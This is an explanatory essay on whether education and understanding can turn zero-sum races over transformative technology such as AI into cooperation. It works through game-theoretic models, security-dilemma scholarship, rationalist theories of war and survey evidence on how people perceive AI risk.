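# Can education and understanding reduce zero-sum competition over transformative technology?

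## What competition over a transformative technology is and what education is meant to change

A transformative technology is one that can change the balance of power or the course of society. Nuclear weapons are the usual historical example, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the current one. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues expect AI to reshape the balance of power among nations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson says two barely controlled AI races are already under way, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

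Each competitor's basic choice is whether to race, advancing as fast as possible, or hold back, limiting its speed for safety. Racing may win the lead, but a rushed technology can harm the winner too. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences may grow as the systems become more capable.

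The case for education as a remedy begins with two governments that are racing only because each expects the other to, though both would prefer that neither did. Those expectations can change. If each government learns what the technology could do to it and what the other government actually fears, the argument goes, the reason for racing disappears, without anyone first having to win a war or set up a world government. Education in this sense goes well beyond schooling and includes intelligence briefings, war games, scientists' warnings, public campaigns and private talks between well-connected people from rival states.

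The argument works if, as it first supposes, two real competitors would each prefer that neither raced. Game theory has a few terms for describing what each competitor prefers.

### The games

A situation is zero-sum if whatever one side gains the other loses, as when two states divide a fixed strip of disputed land. It is positive-sum if both can gain, as when two nuclear powers set up a hotline that makes accidental war less likely. A zero-sum belief is the belief that a situation is zero-sum, whether or not it is. A technology race can cause an accident that harms both sides, so one side's loss is not always the other's gain. People can still easily believe the race is zero-sum because only one competitor can be first.

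Two games describe most of the positive-sum cases. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both hold back: think of two firms that would each profit from skipping safety tests, and would each be better off if neither could. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race if it does not: think of two firms that would each happily run the tests, if only they were sure the other was running them too. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any one of them can desert to chase a rabbit. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), set out the two games as rankings of the same four outcomes, from best (1) to worst (4):

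| Outcome, seen from one side | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
| It races, the other holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back, the other races | 4 | 4 |

Only the top two rows differ, but a great deal hangs on them. Convince a stag hunter that its rival will hold back, and it holds back as well. Convince a player in a one-off prisoner's dilemma of the same thing, and it still races, now with better prospects. (Jervis adds that a prisoner's dilemma repeated indefinitely behaves more like a stag hunt, because each side then has future cooperation to lose.)

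Even in a stag hunt, a modest amount of fear can be enough to ruin things. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2023), give the payoffs for a state with stag-hunt preferences: 1 if both hold back, 0 if both race, *g* if it races alone and −*l* if it holds back alone, where *g* is less than 1 and *l* is more than 0. They then add a probability, μ, that the rival is a "bad type" who races no matter what. Assume the best about everyone else, so that any rival who is not a bad type holds back. Holding back then earns (1 − μ) − μ*l* on average, and racing earns (1 − μ)*g*. Holding back is worth it only if

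μ ≤ (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*).

If, for illustration, *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 2, the cut-off is 0.2. A government that is 75 percent sure of its rival's good character will still race, because its 25 percent doubt exceeds the cut-off. If the rival reasons the same way about the government, both will race, even if both are peaceable.

Under the formula, powerful technologies are a hard case because the worse it is to be left behind, the larger *l* becomes and the less fear it takes to start a race. With *l* = 9, the cut-off falls to about 5 percent. Jervis's example is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two sides could have disagreed about what to do even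 if they had agreed completely about Soviet intentions.

### Where the fear comes from

A security dilemma arises when steps one side takes to defend itself look threatening to the other, which responds in kind. In one of Jervis's examples, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could attack any other state's coast, trade and colonies.

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz began from the fact that groups often live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each has to worry about attack and acquires power to protect itself, which makes the others less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst." The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, a lecture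 at the University of Notre Dame, Butterfield observed that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, historians often find that each side was half right and that both were caught in a predicament that set them at cross-purposes. The idea had little influence for the next two decades. According to a tribute by the later theorists Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler in CESRAN's *The Perceptions of Robert Jervis*, Jervis became the towering figure on the subject from the mid-1970s.

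Jervis also gave the clearest statement of why understanding might matter, writing that the dilemma operates "much more strongly if statesmen do not understand it." A government that knows its own arms are defensive tends to assume that everyone else knows it too, so it takes a rival's objection as proof that the rival is hostile. In the 1949 Senate hearings on the treaty that founded the NATO alliance, Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed. Neither considered that the Soviet Union might object because it was frightened. By the 1970s most American decision makers accepted this possibility, and Jervis counted the change among the reasons for détente, the easing of Cold War tension.

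The founders disagreed about whether leaders could learn this. In *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* (2008), Wheeler shows that Butterfield saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming mutual suspicion, while Herz thought adversaries could learn to recognise each other's hostility as a defensive response to their own actions. Booth and Wheeler side with Herz in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008). They use "security dilemma sensibility" to mean the ability to see the role of fear in a rival's behaviour, including fear that one has provoked oneself. Their example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who offered to remove the Soviet forces that most alarmed the West.

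### Four things to teach

"Understanding" covers at least four lessons, which have different effects. They change what the players think the payoffs are, or what they expect the other player to do, but not the actual payoffs in the table. That can be enough to change the players' choices because, as Jervis points out, decision makers act on the vulnerability they feel.

One lesson is how dangerous the technology is. A government that learns that a rushed weapon or AI system could escape its control should find racing less attractive, whether or not its rival races too. But if both sides come to see mutual racing as the worst outcome, worse even than being left behind, the stag hunt becomes a game of Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will never back down. Greater fear of mutual racing then makes each side's threat to race more powerful.

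Education can also teach competitors what a rival intends and fears. This directly affects μ, the estimated chance of facing a competitor who will race regardless. It helps only if the truth is reassuring, because an accurate lesson about an aggressive rival rightly raises μ.

Competitors can also learn what they would both gain by cooperating, an outcome they sometimes fail even to list. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, ahead of the Russians. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone, and if both built. The author conceded that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but never mentioned the fourth case, in which neither built.

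The remaining lesson is the security dilemma, in which each side's fear feeds the other's. Understanding it helps a government interpret evidence about its rivals, though it gives no information about any particular rival. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is aggressive at 10 percent and then sees it build up its forces. If the government believes that only aggressive states do this, it becomes certain that its rival is aggressive. If it knows that frightened but peaceable states do it too, say 60 percent of the time, its estimate under Bayes' rule rises only to about 16 percent. That is still below the 20 percent at which, with the first set of payoffs above, fear alone makes racing the only sensible choice. The lesson also applies to a government's own conduct. Van Jackson, in *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, wants American officials to ask how every new base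 agreement, tariff or military exercise makes the United States more secure, and how it feeds China's view of American intentions.

### Four levels of outcome

A programme that teaches any of this can succeed by changing what people believe, what they say they support, what they choose when it requires personal sacrifice, or what governments or firms do. Claims that education "works" are often about beliefs or stated support, although the hope is that it will change what governments or firms do.

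Research on climate change shows how these levels can differ, because psychologists have measured several of them in the same people. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* describes an experiment with 51,224 participants from 60 countries. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a literary text. They then measured agreement with statements such as "climate change is a global emergency", support for nine policies such as higher carbon taxes, and willingness to work through an optional, tedious number-screening task to plant trees.

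The same intervention can affect measures like these differently. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* compares three messages about what other people think or do. None of them raised belief in climate change, but one raised support for policy. Another made people more willing to post about the climate on social media, yet they planted fewer trees than the control group. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports tests in which telling people the size of their own carbon footprint, a method that environmental agencies promote widely, did not change behaviour. So people do not move through the levels in a fixed order, and a message that increases easy actions can reduce harder ones.

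When an effect on people's intentions does carry over to their behaviour, it tends to shrink. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) pooled 47 experiments that had changed what people intended to do. Intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations on average, and behaviour by 0.36. Habit, cost and other aims also influence what people do when the time comes to act.

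Changing what governments do is harder still than changing what individuals do, and there is less evidence about it. Leaders, too, can learn a lesson without acting on it, and *Learning and foreign policy*, by Jack Levy, treats learning and acting as separate questions. Harry Truman invoked the "lessons of Munich" over Korea, and Anthony Eden did so over Suez. Both knew the lesson, but it may not have shaped their decisions, since leaders can also cite history to win support for a decision they have already made. The people who are convinced may also not be the ones who decide. Jackson tried to apply security dilemma sensibility while working in the Pentagon under President Obama, and reports that almost none of the policies chosen reflected that advice. Leaders in a race also face an obstacle that tree planters do not. A leader who has absorbed all four lessons and would gladly hold back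 may still race because the rival has absorbed none of them.

### Who thinks it could work

People's views on education follow from their views on what drives races. Some writers, including Booth and Wheeler, Jackson, and, on AI, the Hong Kong philosophers Boris Babic and Brian Wong, put much of the blame on misperception. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026), Babic and Wong say that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race. Their main argument is that many countries can use the same AI model at once, so one country's use takes nothing from another. That is true of software and a fair point about trade, but it does less to settle the military question, since two states can run identical models and still fear what the other will do with them. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, makes a narrower claim that is harder to dispute,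 which is that stability depends on what decision makers believe about the technology, whatever it can really do. A false belief that a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon could start a war.

Structural realists, who explain state behaviour by the lack of any authority above states, accept the security dilemma but draw the opposite conclusion from it. They think the fear is mostly justified. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, finds that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. John Mearsheimer, as quoted in India's World's summary of *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, holds that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete." On this view, education would help leaders understand the dilemma better but wouldn't change how they behave. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge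 and Hochberg, 2026) starts from AI's potential to amplify a state's power and, as its title indicates, opposes negotiated limits.

Others think understanding helps only when enforceable agreements back it up. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a sincere and well-understood promise may not last. Jervis argued that when each side is willing to cooperate if the other does, inspection can relieve immediate worries and warn of later ones. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, likewise stresses being able to tell whether others are cooperating or cheating. This is difficult with AI because, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out, also in the 2025 collection, its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical. Inspectors would therefore have to see a state's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form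 a cartel to make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones.

Jervis does not fit neatly into any of these camps. He blames statesmen for misunderstanding the security dilemma, but in the same article he warns that being sensitive to it makes a state more likely to mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbour, as Britain did with Hitler. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Francis Gavin recalls reading a later Jervis article several times before realising, to his astonishment, that Jervis did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War.

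## Finding out whether a competition rests on misunderstanding or on a real conflict of interest

When two firms race each other, an outsider can't easily tell whether each would gladly stop if the other did or each is simply trying to win. Telling these cases apart requires asking what each firm would do if it had correct beliefs about the technology and its rival. A small numerical game shows how much the firms' choices can depend on those beliefs.

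### One game, worked through

Suppose two sides each choose once between racing and holding back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 4. Whether one side races or both do, there is also a probability *p* of a disaster that leaves both with 0. Racing alone is then worth 10(1 − *p*) on average, and racing together is worth 4(1 − *p*) to each.

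| One side's average payoff | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It races, the other holds back | 8 | 5 |
| Both race | 3.2 | 2 |
| It holds back, the other races | 0 | 0 |

A side that is sure its rival will hold back gets 6 by holding back too and 10(1 − *p*) by racing, so it races if *p* is below 0.4. A side that is sure its rival will race gets 0 by holding back and 4(1 − *p*) by racing, so it races unless disaster is certain. When *p* is below 0.4, racing is therefore better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *p* is above 0.4, the game is a stag hunt, because each side does best by doing what it expects its rival to do.

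Learning about the danger can change the game. Two governments that had put *p* at 0.2 and learn that it is really 0.5 no longer want to race against a rival that holds back, but they may still race if they doubt that the rival will hold back. Let *q* be the probability that one government assigns to the other holding back. At *p* = 0.5, holding back is worth 6*q* and racing is worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so the government should hold back only if *q* is at least 2/3. A government that is 60 percent sure that its rival will hold back will race, even though it knows that the race has an even chance of ruining it.

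For any *p* above 0.4, the trust required is 2(1 − *p*)/(3*p*). It falls as the danger rises, to 44 percent at *p* = 0.6 and 17 percent at *p* = 0.8, but it stays above zero as long as *p* is below 1.

The game gives disaster a score of 0, no worse than defeat, which may be too mild. Suppose disaster instead leaves each side with −*D*. With *D* = 10, the game becomes a stag hunt at *p* = 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the trust required at *p* = 0.5 drops from 2/3 to 1/4. But however large *D* is, a side that is certain its rival will race still has no reason to hold back. Its expected score is −*pD* if it holds back and 4(1 − *p*) − *pD* if it races. The expected loss from disaster, *pD*, is the same in both cases because the rival's racing already creates the whole risk, so holding back only gives up the chance of winning the prize.

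Holding back becomes best regardless of the rival only if a second racer adds to the danger. Say that one racer brings disaster with probability 0.5 and two racers bring it with probability 0.75, as they would if each independently had an even chance of causing it. Against a rival certain to race, holding back now gives −0.5*D* and racing gives 1 − 0.75*D*. Holding back is better once *D* exceeds 4. If the second racer raises the probability only to 0.55, *D* has to exceed 36. (If a lone racer runs little risk and two run a great deal, racing alone can stay attractive, and the result is Chicken.)

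There are therefore two lessons about danger to teach, and a government can accept one without the other. A government may agree that the race could destroy everyone and still join, because it thinks the race will happen whether or not it takes part.

### When competitors can watch each other and change speed

Real developers choose their speed continually and react to one another. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, 2026) models this with two AI firms. At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, racing flat out. Its capability is the running total of its past speeds. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, *g*, which is slower than racing. There is no risk of disaster while the leading firm's capability stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it exceeds that level, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can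 happen at any moment, and it can become more likely as the gap widens. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate, β.

The firms can race forever, or they can "pace", which means catching up with the safety line and then advancing along it together at speed *g*. Which of these can last depends on the "effective hazard", Fudenberg and Koh's term for a single number that summarizes the risk of disaster in a race that starts from the safety line and never stops.

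| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two cut-offs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing |

A racing firm moves faster than a pacing one by 1 − *g*. Profits grow at α − β when the firms advance together and at α when one advances alone. At the lower cut-off, the risk exactly offsets the extra growth both firms would get from racing together, and at the upper one, it offsets the extra growth a firm would get by pulling ahead. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1.

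In the bottom range, learning that a rival is well-meaning doesn't help, because each firm prefers the racing payoff to pacing and can secure it whatever the other does. In the top range, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never slows.

In the middle range, the result depends on what the firms expect of each other. Both would earn more by pacing, but if each expects the other to race, both will race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing. The leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is only about 1.5 percent, but a firm that cares only about profit and expects its rival to race will race too.

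Pacing is more attractive to firms when the risk is higher, safety research is faster and the firms are more patient. The model includes only the firms' own lost profits, so firms that also cared about everyone else's losses would pace more readily. If capability is already far ahead of safety, waiting for safety to catch up sacrifices so much growth, and leaves the firms exposed for so long, that the leader may prefer to keep racing. Educating the firms can therefore fail at that stage even if it would have worked earlier.

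Hidden capabilities make restraint harder because they weaken the threat of retaliation. In the middle range, each firm can pace because it expects the other to speed up if it does. But AI firms use new models internally before they release them. Suppose that a rival sees a new model only after a lag, *L*. A firm that breaks the understanding can race for the whole lag before anyone responds, gaining a lasting lead of *L*(1 − *g*). With *g* = ½ and a lag of six months, the lead equals three months of work at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range pacing survives only up to some maximum lag. Two pairs of firms with the same beliefs and goodwill could therefore behave differently just because one pair can see each other's progress sooner. Evaluators working inside the firms, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, could shorten the lag.

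More visibility does not always help, though. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm decides only when to stop for good, and suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. The firms always race until disaster strikes if trust is low, almost always stop if it is high, and may do either in between. If each firm can quickly learn that the other has stopped, stopping first is safer because the rival can soon follow. But a firm also loses less by racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait for proof, neither stops.

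In one example, the danger is extreme and each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop at all. The firms can stop together if the average delay in noticing a stop is longer than about 2.3 units of time or shorter than about 0.56. Between those values, they can only race. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore end an understanding between the firms that a larger improvement would protect.

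### A moratorium between states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two states would each choose to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all economically relevant domains. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but the paper assumes, based on surveys of AI researchers, that a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system. Loss of control harms both states by an amount *C*, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

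For two evenly matched states, Roussel and colleagues' formulas give these values of *C*:

| Situation | A mutual pause becomes stable | Pausing becomes best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, small technical uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, but the loser keeps 30 percent of the winner's benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, larger technical uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

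The states are in a stag hunt between the two values in each row. In the first row, for example, states that think losing control would be five times as bad as victory would be good may pause or race, depending on what each expects the other to do. The second row shows that learning about the prize can matter as much as learning about the danger. A state that learns it would still do tolerably well after losing the race needs less fear of losing control to hold back.

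Pausing can become a state's best choice here whatever the other state does, for the reason shown in the worked game. A careful state still has some chance of winning, and if it wins the system is safe, so its own restraint lowers the total risk. This also weakens the model as an argument for a moratorium. Someone still wins when both states pause, so the "pause" in the formulas is closer to very careful development than to a ban.

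When the states are unequal, they may face different incentives. Roussel and colleagues describe a situation they call Subversion, in which the leader is frightened enough to pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, the laggard cuts corners to gamble for an advantage if the two are highly hostile and it is close behind. If it is far behind or only moderately hostile, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. Teaching the leader about the danger does little when the laggard is the one gambling.

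Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries and the founding of AI safety institutes. These are signs of worry, but most are statements or offices, and we can't infer from them whether any government thinks losing control would be 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, let alone 8.9 times.

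### Why perfect understanding might not be enough

Even if education succeeded completely, and each side knew exactly how strong the other was and what it wanted, they could still fight. The political scientist James Fearon explains how in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

War is costly, so there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer to it. If one state has a 60 percent chance of winning, a split of about 60–40 gives each side roughly what it could expect from fighting, without the dead and the destruction. Fearon asks what keeps rational leaders from agreeing on such a split and finds two convincing answers. One is private information, which leaders have a reason to misrepresent. The other is a commitment problem, the inability of a side to bind itself to keep a promise that it will later have reason to break. (Fearon found a third possibility, that some stakes can't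 be divided, less compelling. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are really commitment problems as well.)

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 illustrates private information. Japan's leaders knew how much their army had improved and how weak Russia was in the region. The Tsar's advisers did not, and thought Japan would never dare to attack. Japan could not simply tell them, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan. Fearon also proves, for a simple bargaining game, that letting a state announce its resolve beforehand does not change the risk of war, because a weak state would make the same announcement as a strong one.

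The same difficulty arises in a stag hunt, where each side needs some reason to believe the other's promise to hold back. Fearon remarks that this game "would seem easily resolved by communication", which is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks it needs an elaborate programme of education. If both sides are known to want mutual restraint, a phone call should be enough. But in the worked game at *p* = 0.5, a side that intends to race gets 5 if the other side holds back and only 2 if the other side races, so it too will promise to hold back.

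Still, believable information would solve the problem, whereas it would not solve a commitment problem, as Fearon's case of a declining power shows. In a simple version, two states dispute something worth 1 a year. Each values next year's share at 90 percent of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. The declining state has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today and a 30 percent chance from next year onwards, and war would do it damage worth 2.

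Fighting today is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to the declining state. Fighting next year would be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, so from then on the rising state can avoid war by leaving it 0.1 a year, which is also worth 1. Even if the rising state gives up everything this year, peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to the declining state. That is less than 3, so the declining state attacks today.

Both states would have done better with a permanent 60–40 split, worth 6 to the rising state and 4 to the declining one, and both know this. Neither is mistaken about the other's motives. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not an attack. The rising state could promise to keep to 60–40, but next year it would have every reason to ask for more, and no court could stop it.

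Fearon finds some of this in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not credibly promise to limit its aims in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon does not think this fear alone caused the war, but it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

Commitment problems also arise when striking first brings a large advantage, and when the disputed thing is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted in order to defend Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the gain to press for more. The Finnish case is probably the closest parallel to a technology race, because a state that concedes the lead in AI may also be conceding its position in every later negotiation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's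 argument to AI and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

### Testing the two explanations

Private information and commitment problems usually occur together in history, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) separated them in the laboratory. Commitment problems made conflict much more common. When power was shifting between the players, adding private information made no significant difference. Quek then compared the results with Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War, to see whether real leaders had reasoned as the theory predicts.

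This result counts against the idea that understanding is enough, but how strongly depends on the setting. The comparison concerns situations in which power is already shifting, which gives the players a strong reason to fight even without private information. It doesn't show that private information is harmless between rivals whose relative power is stable. Laboratory participants also lack the decades of mutual suspicion that real rivals may have to overcome.

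Other work points the same way, however. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) notes that explanations based on information often account poorly for long wars, since years of fighting should teach each side a good deal about the other's strength. Tingley's laboratory experiments, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), found that when strength was shifting, making later rounds matter more led to more costly breakdowns in bargaining. Jervis's point that repetition makes a prisoner's dilemma easier to escape therefore has a limit. If a rival is growing stronger, caring more about the future also means caring more about how that rival will behave once it is stronger.

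Another experiment on shifting power had a more hopeful result. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high costs of fighting almost eliminated such wars, provided that the rising power's first offer was large enough. The worked example is similar. If war costs the declining state more than 4 instead of 2, fighting today is worth less than 1, so the declining state does better to accept what the rising state can offer this year, even if it gets nothing afterwards.

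Information about how destructive a war would be does help with commitment problems. If a declining state learns that war would be far more destructive than it thought, that can change its view of whether it is worth fighting, though learning that its rival is sincere does not. The resulting peace may be very unequal, so a government might reasonably resist being persuaded.

### The argument from uncertain intentions

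Mearsheimer's version of structural realism gives another reason to doubt that understanding helps. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he starts from five premises: no authority stands above states, great powers can always do one another some harm, no state can be certain of another's intentions, great powers want above all to survive, and they think rationally about how to do so.

These premises can all be true even if no state is aggressive. But a government can count a rival's missiles and can't be sure of its leaders' intentions. Even a correct reading of those intentions may be out of date after the next election or coup. A state that wrongly trusts a rival may not survive to correct the mistake, and it has nobody to call for help. Mearsheimer concludes that a prudent great power will gain as much power as it can at its rivals' expense. On this view, education can at most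 teach what a rival intends now, which is a poor guide to the next twenty years.

Fearon replies that the lack of a world government explains why nothing prevents a war, but not why two states that would both lose by fighting fail to strike a bargain. If one of them arms and frightens the other into attacking, somebody has miscalculated, and a theory of war still has to explain why signals and negotiation couldn't have corrected the mistake. But Fearon accepts that the lack of a world government may well foster arms races, so his reply is stronger against a theory of war than against a theory of racing.

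The worked game suggests that states do not need certainty that a rival will hold back. At *p* = 0.5 and with a disaster payoff of 0, a government can hold back even if it thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its rival will race. If the disaster payoff is −10, it can tolerate a three-in-four chance. Mearsheimer is surely right that some doubt always remains, but his conclusion follows only if that doubt stays above the relevant cut-off, which will vary with the rival and the technology.

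Some evidence suggests that this doubt is hard to dispel. For *How Intractable is the Security Dilemma?*, Bell and Quek (2025) ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted people to think about four things that scholars expect to ease the dilemma: whether defensive weapons can be told from offensive ones, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these readily reduced the sense of threat. The participants were members of the public, so the result is better evidence about quick persuasion than about what an official might learn over a career.

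### Caring about who gains more

A further objection comes from the political scientist Joseph Grieco, who argued in the 1980s that states judge a deal partly by the gap it leaves between them and their partner, because a partner may later become an enemy. He wrote a state's satisfaction as its own payoff minus *k* times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds its own. If *k* is 0, the state cares only about its own gain. The larger *k* is, the more the state minds being behind and enjoys being ahead.

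A little concern about the gap between the two sides is enough to turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. At *p* = 0.5, mutual restraint is still worth 6, because it leaves no gap, but racing alone is now worth 5 + 5*k*. Once *k* exceeds 0.2, racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, even if both sides agree about the danger and trust each other completely. A state that cared only about the gap would be in a zero-sum game, and would not even mind the disaster, because it leaves the two sides level.

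Two replies from 1991 narrow the objection. Duncan Snidal showed that concern for relative gains matters most when there are only two states. With many, a loss relative to one partner can be offset by gains relative to others. The objection is therefore weaker for trade among dozens of countries than for a technology with two front-runners. Robert Powell argued that a state's concern for relative gains depends on its circumstances. States worry about a rival's gain when the rival could use it against them in a war, and they worry less when using force would do too much damage to be worthwhile. On Powell's account, *k* depends on the technology and the military situation. A briefing could lower *k* by correcting an exaggerated estimate of a lead's military value, but it would confirm an estimate that was already accurate.

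People's attitudes to relative gains are also more complicated than a single *k* implies. In *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, Yeung and Quek (2022) ran a survey experiment during the trade war between China and the United States. People wanted their own country to gain more when both would gain from trade, but if the other country would lose, concern for its losses offset that preference, so they did not support impoverishing a rival to get ahead. However, they were judging trade, and a rival's prosperity is easier to accept than its possession of a decisive weapon.

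### Questions to ask about a real competition

An adviser can ask six questions to find out whether a competition rests on misunderstanding or on a real conflict of interest. It is best to ask them about each competitor separately, since the answer may be different for a leader than for a laggard.

1. Would it still race if it were certain that its rival would hold back? At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Both answers suggest a stag hunt. Since anyone can give such an answer, it is worth checking what a competitor did when it was comfortably ahead, or when a rival really did slow down.

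2. Would it hold back even if it were certain that its rival would race? If so, it doesn't need reassurance. The answer is likely to depend on whether it thinks that its own racing adds to the danger.

3. What could it learn that would change either answer? If its position rests on an estimate of the danger, or of what a lead is worth, there is something to teach. The truth may be unwelcome: a careful study that lowers *p* from 0.5 to 0.2 turns the stag hunt in the worked game back into a prisoner's dilemma. If no fact would change its mind, its interests probably do conflict with its rival's.

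4. If one side cheated, how long would the other take to notice, and how far ahead would the cheat be by then?

5. Would an agreement that suits both sides today still suit them if one became much stronger? If not, even sincere promises are worth little without something to enforce them.

6. Would it turn down a gain for itself because its rival would gain more? If it would, could the rival actually use that gain as a weapon?

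A competition will often rest partly on misunderstanding and partly on a real conflict of interest, as it did in July 1914. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. A clear message from St Petersburg, if Berlin had believed it, might have ended that hope. But German leaders could not have learned from any message what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans a few years later.

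## Teaching competitors about the danger they share

A warning about a dangerous technology can slow a race only if people believe it and that belief makes them less willing to race. There is fairly good evidence that facts can change what people believe, but much less that believing in a danger makes them hold back.

### Whether people believe the warning

In March 2026 about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard University on whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in the same survey before and after.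 Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Estimates moved most, by about 12 points, among people who had heard only a little about the subject. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

The audience was friendly and put the danger at about even odds before Soares spoke. The study had no comparison group, Soares helped to run it, and some people may have given the answer they thought he wanted. Still, newcomers changed their views more than experienced participants did, which is what one would expect if the arguments themselves had some effect.

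People whose friends and party think otherwise would be a harder audience. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people judge scientific risks, argues that they often reason in an identity-protective way, weighing evidence to keep the beliefs that mark them as members of their group. This can make sense for an individual, because one voter's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but a voter can lose friends over the wrong opinion. Kahan and colleagues found that the Americans who did best on tests of scientific knowledge and numeracy were the most divided over climate change, not the most worried about it. Kahan thinks this is because people who reason well are also better at defending what their side already thinks. If opinion on AI splits the same way, more teaching could simply produce two better-informed camps.

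Democrats and Republicans so far disagree less about the danger of AI than about the need to lead in it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), from the same month, found that 54 percent of Republicans but only 34 percent of Democrats called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. Kahan's theory would therefore predict more resistance to the message "we should risk our lead" than to "this is dangerous".

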